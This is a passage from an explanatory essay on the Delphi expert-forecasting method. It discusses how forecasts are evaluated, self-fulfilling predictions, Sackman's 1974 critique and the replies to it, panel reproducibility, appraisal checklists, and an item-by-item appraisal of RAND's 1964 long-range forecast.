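The institute reports that about 70% of the topics had come true, including those that were partly realised. If only fully realised topics count, the average for the five surveys is 19%. The institute notes that the fifth survey did worse than the first, which is true for fully realised topics (10% compared with 28%). But if partly realised topics are included, the fifth survey did slightly better (68% compared with 64%).

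"Partly realised" can cover very different outcomes. Suppose the topic is that most homes will have a robot that cleans and cooks. Robot vacuum cleaners would make it partly true, although they cannot cook and most homes do not have one. As with the air travel statements, if a topic has no threshold, evaluators have to decide afterwards how much is enough.

These categories also do not measure whether the experts chose the right date. They describe what had happened by the time of the evaluation, while the forecasts covered up to 30 years. Suppose a panel correctly predicts that 60 of 100 technologies will arrive within 20 years and the other 40 between years 21 and 30. An evaluation after 20 years would score this panel at 60%. Another panel might predict that all 100 would arrive within five years. If 70 of them arrived in year 19, it would score 70%, although every date was wrong. A fair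 evaluation would compare each topic's predicted year with the year it came true, and leave out topics that were not yet due.

*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes the institute's procedure for a later evaluation of surveys from the 1990s. Evaluators first judged each topic, then searched public sources for evidence on those they thought wholly or partly realised. They sent experts a questionnaire about topics whose status they could not judge objectively, and settled the final classification in meetings and similar consultations. The search for evidence should catch some topics wrongly judged to be realised. But if evaluators search only for topics they already believe to be realised, they will miss technologies that exist without their knowledge. Where a topic is so vague that experts have to vote on whether it came true, the evaluation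 compares one set of opinions with another.

### When the forecast helps to bring about the event

Japan's surveys are also meant to influence what happens. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, call them a basic tool for planning the country's research policy. For the ninth survey, NISTEP chose topics by asking "what we should do from now onward" to reach future goals. Cuhls (2016) writes that such foresight is more about shaping the future than predicting it, and that its results supported the national strategy Innovation 25.

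If the government funds a technology because experts expect it to succeed, the funding may be the reason it succeeds. That could be a good outcome for the policy, but it makes the experts look more perceptive than they were. Conversely, if a panel predicts a shortage of engineers and universities respond by training more, the shortage may never occur, and an evaluator would record the forecast as a failure.

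One of the panelists in the 1964 study objected that forecasts of this kind are circular, because stating a probability can change it. Gordon and Helmer answered with a short argument. Let f(x) be the probability that an event will happen if the panel announces a probability of *x*. The panel can still give a correct forecast if there is a value at which

f(x) = x

For example, suppose a new battery has a 20% chance of succeeding if the panel announces that it has no chance, and each extra percentage point in the announcement attracts enough money to add half a point. If the panel announces a probability x, the real chance is then f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. An announcement of 20% raises the real chance to 30%, so the forecast is too low. An announcement of 40% is consistent, because the real chance is also 40%. The same method works for a warning, where a higher announced probability makes the event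 less likely. If f(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x, for instance, the consistent forecast is 20%.

In practice, nobody knows the function *f*, and a panelist who wants the battery to succeed has a reason to announce more than 40%. Gordon and Helmer admitted that panelists might be tempted to influence the future in this way. An evaluator who later finds the battery on sale could check how similar technologies fared without a favourable forecast. If they succeeded about as often, the forecast probably had little influence on the result, but the panel also deserves less credit for predicting it.

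## Judging quality: creativity, credibility and objectivity

Readers cannot check a forecast for 2050 before 2050, and no later event will test most guidelines, so they have to judge most Delphis by how the convener ran them. In *Review of Delphi-based scenario studies*, Nowack, Endrikat and Guenther (2011) approached this problem using the example of Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist whom they call the father of modern scenario planning. Kahn wrote about possible futures, including nuclear war, and stressed the need to think the unthinkable. He could rely on "genius forecasting" because he had great intelligence, an assertive personality and RAND's research staff. Nowack and colleagues asked how people without his gifts could produce foresight that is creative, credible and objective at the same time, and saw Delphi as a promising option.

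### Three criteria

A Delphi is creative if it gives its users possibilities they had not considered, with enough reasoning to use them. An open first round, panel members with different backgrounds, and having people write down their ideas before they see anyone else's all help. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), a review of the early research, cites three brainstorming experiments in which the pooled ideas of people working alone were better than those of groups meeting face to face. Other experiments in the review were inconclusive.

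A Delphi study is credible if an informed outsider has good reason to take it seriously. The outsider needs to see how the convener chose the panelists, what the panelists know about the subject, why they gave their answers and how many dropped out. These details are a stronger reason to believe the result than a famous name is, though the name may persuade more people.

A Delphi is objective if the result depends on what the panelists know, and not on what the convener, the funder or any panelist wants. Fixing the rules in advance helps, as does having a second person check the summaries. But a convener can still bias the result through the background information given to the panel before the first round. In a 1938 study that Sackman describes, the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked 246 people how many members the US Communist Party would have the following year. The middle half of their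 answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After McGregor gave them membership figures for the past five years that were five times too high, the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000. Another 376 people received the correct figures, and the middle half of their answers ran from 33,000 to 38,000. Both sets of figures produced close agreement, so a reader who saw only the spread could not tell which group had the false ones.

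Nowack and colleagues reviewed studies that combined Delphi with scenarios and set out the range of possible designs. They recommended using Delphi in only one phase of scenario work, so that the convener can design it for a single purpose. A scenario project might first collect factors that could change the future, then estimate how each will develop, and finally combine the estimates into a few consistent stories. Collecting factors requires open questions, some outsiders and no consensus threshold, while estimating how they will develop requires precise items and people who know the subject. If one panel tries to do both, it may vote out an unusual idea before anyone has worked out its consequences.

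Under this advice, the scenario team has to do the other phases without the panel. If the experts only estimated factors the team chose, the team can't present the finished stories as the experts' view of the future.

How much each criterion matters depends on the purpose of the study. In the German essay *Kann Delphi nur Zukunftsforschung?* ("Can Delphi only do futures research?"), Homberg, Hirt and colleagues (2024) suggest that futures researchers use Delphi to open up possibilities, while health researchers use it to narrow them down to a standard. In one of their examples, 350 experts judged 56 statements about energy supply in 2040 and beyond. In another, 61 panelists worked out a definition of treatment-resistant depression for use in clinical trials. An unusual idea could be the most valuable result of the energy study, whereas the trial researchers needed a definition they would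 all use. Homberg and colleagues offer this contrast as a hypothesis, based on their experience and illustrated with four studies. There are many exceptions, since doctors sometimes need new ideas and some forecasters want a single date.

### Where the criteria conflict

Convergence can remove the ideas that make a study creative. Suppose twenty people estimate the chance that a software fault will stop a city's trains for a month within ten years. Eighteen answer 1%. The other two answer 30%, because they know that every signal depends on one supplier. If these two see that the median is 1% and lower their answers to 10%, the mean falls from 3.9% to 1.9% and the median doesn't change. The panel now looks closer to agreement, but a scenario planner would have wanted to hear about the supplier. The convener can keep such warnings by publishing unusual ideas and their reasons in a separate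 list, however the panel rated them.

Experts may also reject ideas for being unfamiliar. OBrien describes a study in which Nutt compared health plans from groups of experts with plans from groups of consumers. The experts' plans were of considerably higher quality, while the consumers' plans were more innovative but unacceptable to the experts. The experts may have been right, since a new plan can also be a bad one. Still, if both groups had voted on one list, an expert majority could have removed the consumers' main contribution.

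Famous panelists make a study more credible, but not necessarily more accurate. Gordon recalls that the contributors to the 1964 forecast included the physicist Dennis Gabor and the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel, as well as Asimov and Clarke. Sackman thought that prestigious people attract others to a panel, but that younger and more obscure panelists might put more work into their answers. Because the answers were anonymous and the 1964 study had six panels, a reader could not tell from the list of contributors whether Gabor had answered a particular question or agreed with the median.

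Good credentials can also hide a shared interest. Sackman relays a case from a 1973 series in *The New Yorker* about a Delphi that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little used to advise the US government on a safety limit for asbestos fibres in workplace air. According to the series, all but one member of the health panel had been paid consultants to the asbestos industry or had accepted its support for their research. The exception, Dr. Selikoff, asked why the panel should guess at the biological effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them. Even an unbiased calculation of the panel's median would have reflected the industry's choice of whom to fund. The question also called for a review of the evidence rather than a Delphi.

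Anonymity helps panelists speak candidly but makes them less accountable. Sackman described circular buck-passing, in which the convener can say he only reported what the panel thought, the panelists can blame nameless colleagues, and the decision maker can say he followed the best advice available. Sackman also doubted that people take as much care when nobody can hold them to their answers.

Anonymity may increase candour less than conveners assume. O'Brien found 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous and identified responses to questionnaires. Thirteen reported no difference, and most of the researchers who did find one thought it had little practical importance. But someone who signs a questionnaire usually reveals their name only to a researcher. A Delphi panelist may be more worried about a boss on the same panel, so these studies don't rule out a benefit from anonymity.

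A convener can keep most of the protection of anonymity and restore some accountability by publishing the panelists' names, qualifications and interests but not who gave which answer. An independent person can hold the list linking names to answers and check the published figures against it. The convener should also sign the summaries, since the panel did not write them.

### Sackman's case against Delphi

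RAND itself published the best-known attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*, in April 1974. Barry Boehm, who helped develop Wideband Delphi, had started the project because he was convinced an evaluation was overdue. Sackman compared the methods of about 150 Delphi studies with the standards that American psychologists and educational researchers had set for tests and questionnaires.

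These standards require test developers to report how precise their results are, how they chose their items and whom they tested. Sackman found that Delphi conveners rarely did any of this. Many had written their items without systematically testing them, and he showed that panelists can interpret a vague item in different ways. Asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace, one panelist could think of printed books and answer the sixteenth century, while another could think of home computers around the world and answer the twenty-first.

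He also accused conveners of collecting snap judgements. As a panelist in a Bell Canada study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the convener he had no confidence in his answers. He was only one panelist, reading as fast as he could, but the instructions had said the questionnaire should take no more than an hour.

His main target was the expert. He could not find a single study that documented each panelist's training and experience well enough to show that they qualified. He also gathered evidence that it might not matter who answered:

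- McGregor and another psychologist, Hadley Cantril, had tested more than 600 people between them and found no significant difference between professionals' and lay people's predictions of social events.
- In the early RAND study by Kaplan and colleagues, the better-informed half of the participants scored 56% for accuracy and the less-informed half 50%.
- Bedford, who worked at Bell Canada, gave the same questionnaire about communication services in the home to 26 experts and 25 housewives, and found "remarkably few differences".
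- Over several years, Sackman asked his graduate students to put events from the 1964 forecast in order. Their rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.70 with the order of the panel's medians.

Sackman admitted that the exercise with his students was informal. It also compared only the predicted order of events. If a panel expects three inventions in 1975, 1985 and 1995, and students expect them in 1990, 2020 and 2060, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the dates differ by up to 65 years.

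The other comparisons are also weaker than they look, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, groups of 26 and 25 would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for the result to be significant on a standard test. Sackman tended to treat "not significant" as "no difference". In Campbell's study of economic forecasts, the more experienced group was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. A lead that large for either group would arise by chance about 10% of the time, but this does not show that experience made no difference. Sackman also cited forecasts of the US gross national product in which the experts' average error was $10 billion, compared with $12 billion from repeating the previous year's increase. He called these effectively the same, although the experts' error was a sixth smaller.

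Experts seem to have shown only a small advantage on broad questions about society. That is still a serious problem for a method promoted mainly for its use of expert opinion, but it does not show that a housewife could replace an engineer who knows how long a factory takes to build.

Sackman's other major charge was that conveners present group suggestion as prediction. He compared Delphi feedback with an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People in a dark room looked at a fixed point of light, which seemed to move because they had nothing to compare it with. Their estimates of the movement differed when they judged alone, but soon converged when they heard one another's estimates in groups of two or three, even though the light had not moved.

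This describes well what can happen when panelists know nothing about a question. It fits less well when they know something, since the median answers of Dalkey's students moved towards the truth more often than away from it. But Sackman did have a real example of a panel agreeing on the wrong answer. In 1952, Helmer asked seven people to predict the US presidential election, and after four rounds they had converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

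Sackman recommended that companies, institutions and governments drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established that it was sound. He allowed that it might have some value as an informal way to explore a subject. In a less often quoted part of his summary, he acknowledged that he had not surveyed the applications comprehensively, and so had suggested but not proven that most Delphi results were unreliable.

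### The replies, and what later work settled

According to OBrien, Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, though he admitted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms. In 1975, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Its senior editor, Harold Linstone, was also co-editing a book on Delphi, so the journal was not a neutral venue.

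Peter Goldschmidt, who replied in the journal that year, agreed that many Delphis had been poor but thought it a mistake to equate the method with its applications. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it is less help to a manager about to pay for a Delphi, who will probably get the usual version rather than the ideal one.

Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, since people use Delphi to obtain considered judgement, not scientific data. His defence works for a policy Delphi, which sets out arguments for someone else to weigh, but not when a convener publishes a date with quartiles around it, because readers will take this as a measurement.

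Linstone and Turoff (1975), in their introduction to *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, answered Delphi's critics in general. They called the method more of an art than a science and listed common reasons for failure, such as conveners imposing their own view of the problem, summarising badly, ignoring disagreement or underestimating how much work they are asking for. Their book ends with a chapter on pitfalls, which include "illusory expertise", "sloppy execution" and "overselling", so they shared several of Sackman's concerns.

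They dismissed other criticisms as "virtual" problems, which are real but not specific to Delphi. Every committee has to choose its members, and every study depends on the honesty of the people who run it. They thought a dishonest summary was more likely to be discovered in a Delphi than in an ordinary group report, presumably because the panelists know what they wrote. Their argument is convincing about honesty but less so about panel selection, since committee members can see who else is in the room and ask what they know, while members of an anonymous panel have to trust the convener.

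Later research has answered part of Sackman's case, his complaint that hardly anyone had tested the method. The experiments counted in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* favour Delphi over simple pooling. But Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991) had already argued in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* that critics should not dismiss Delphi because laboratory results varied, since laboratory Delphis differ from the original method. By the same reasoning, good laboratory results cannot show that a Delphi on energy policy is sound.

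Sackman also wrote that Delphi had almost no critical literature, which is no longer true. He was partly right about group suggestion, since panelists do follow false feedback, but wrong to imply that convergence contains nothing else. Vague items remain common, as the statements about air travel in 2035 show. The question of experts is still open for long-range forecasts, because few people have learned whether their thirty-year predictions came true.

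### Would a second panel give the same answer?

Psychologists expect a good test to give similar results when repeated. Sackman found no Delphi that anyone had repeated later with a new panel, but he discussed McLoughlin's 1969 study, in which two separate panels of experts forecast the same 55 events in parallel. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two panels' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years.

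The forecaster Joseph Martino called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman replied that the true median could lie up to 7 years on either side of the panel's median, a wide band for events within the next 20 years or so. But his figure describes how far apart two panels' medians can be. If both panels vary equally, the standard deviation for one panel's median is 3.54 ÷ √2, or 2.5 years, so the band is about 5 years on either side. A different panel of experts could still have forecast 1977 or 1983 instead of 1980.

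OBrien describes two attempts by Gordon Welty to repeat a study by Rescher on how technology would change American values. Rescher had asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators. Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. With groups of 58 and 192, a test could have missed differences of up to about 15 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Even so, the answers did not depend much on who was asked. This counts in Delphi's favour, but it also makes it hard to see what the senior scientists had contributed.

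Other pairs of panels have differed widely, including the two that rated statements about RNA-based medicines and the two that estimated the risk of AI-assisted malware.

People can also change their minds about a study they took part in. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that, several years after a 1969 Delphi, researchers asked its contributors to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the whole project.

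A convener who cannot afford a second panel can divide the first one at random and run the halves separately. If one half's median is 2034 and the other's is 2040, the convener can report their average, 2037, and use half the difference, 3 years, as a rough estimate of the average's random error. This adds little work beyond a second set of summaries, though each panelist hears fewer reasons. It will not reveal an error that both halves share. To detect one, the convener would have to use a panel from a different background or wait for the event.

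### Checklists for conduct, reporting and appraisal

Researchers have turned many of these concerns into checklists. Khodyakov and colleagues wrote RAND's Delphi Critical Appraisal Tool (DCAT) because existing guidelines mostly covered how to report a finished study, not how to plan one or judge its quality.

| Tool | Field | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| CREDES | Palliative care | Running and reporting a Delphi |
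| ACCORD | Biomedicine | Reporting any consensus method, including Delphi |
| DELPHISTAR | Health and social sciences | Reporting a Delphi |
| DCAT | Any field | Judging the quality of a published Delphi |

DCAT has core items, additional items and a rating of the study's overall quality. A convener can also read it before starting, to see what a critical reader will look for. The reporting checklists are most useful for writing up the results, but they are also worth reading early, because the convener can't reconstruct a dropout's reasons or a change of wording a year later if nobody recorded them.

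A poor study can be reported completely. Suppose a convener writes that the panel consisted of ten friends, that nobody tested the questionnaire and that the study stopped as soon as six members agreed. Little would be missing when the report was checked against a reporting checklist, but an appraiser should give the study a low rating. A careful convener, on the other hand, may leave out details because the journal had no room for them. The reader then cannot tell whether the work was good, and should ask for the missing details before rejecting it.

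Counting how many criteria a study meets can also mislead. The asbestos panel might have met nine out of ten and failed only the one on members' financial ties, but that failure would have been enough reason not to use the result.

### The 1964 forecast, item by item

Gordon and Helmer's long-range forecast is useful to appraise because most of the dates it predicted have passed. The eight questions below follow from the three criteria.

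| Question | What the study offers | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the subject need a panel? | Gordon and Helmer found "a near-vacuum" of tested methods for long-range forecasting | Yes for most items, but they could have extrapolated population growth |
| Can readers see who answered? | They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least once | Yes, but just over half were RAND staff or consultants |
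| Could panelists add ideas? | The science panel's suggestions produced 49 items | Yes |
| Could a stranger tell whether an item came true? | A global satellite system is clear, but "reliable" weather forecasts are not | Only for some items |
| Did the same people answer the same questions each time? | Wording and membership both changed | No, though Gordon and Helmer said so |
| Could another convener repeat the verdicts on agreement? | The conveners judged that the science panel more or less agreed on 10 items | Doubtful |
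| Can readers see the spread and the dissent? | The report gives medians, quartiles and some minority arguments | Yes |
| Did a second panel check the answers? | Each subject had one panel | No |

The study does well on creativity and fairly well on openness. It does less well on objectivity, because the conveners recruited heavily from their own institute and used their own judgement to decide which items were settled. It also contains no tests of statistical significance, which Sackman would have criticised.

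None of this shows which forecasts were right. The forecast for communication satellites was nearly right and the one for fusion power was badly wrong. Both came from the same study, with the same openness about method and the same reliance on RAND, so a reader in 1964 would have rated them about equally. The quartiles were 3 years apart for the satellites and 20 for fusion, which hinted that the satellite forecast was more reliable. But the space panel's ranges were narrow too, and the Moon base it forecast was never built.
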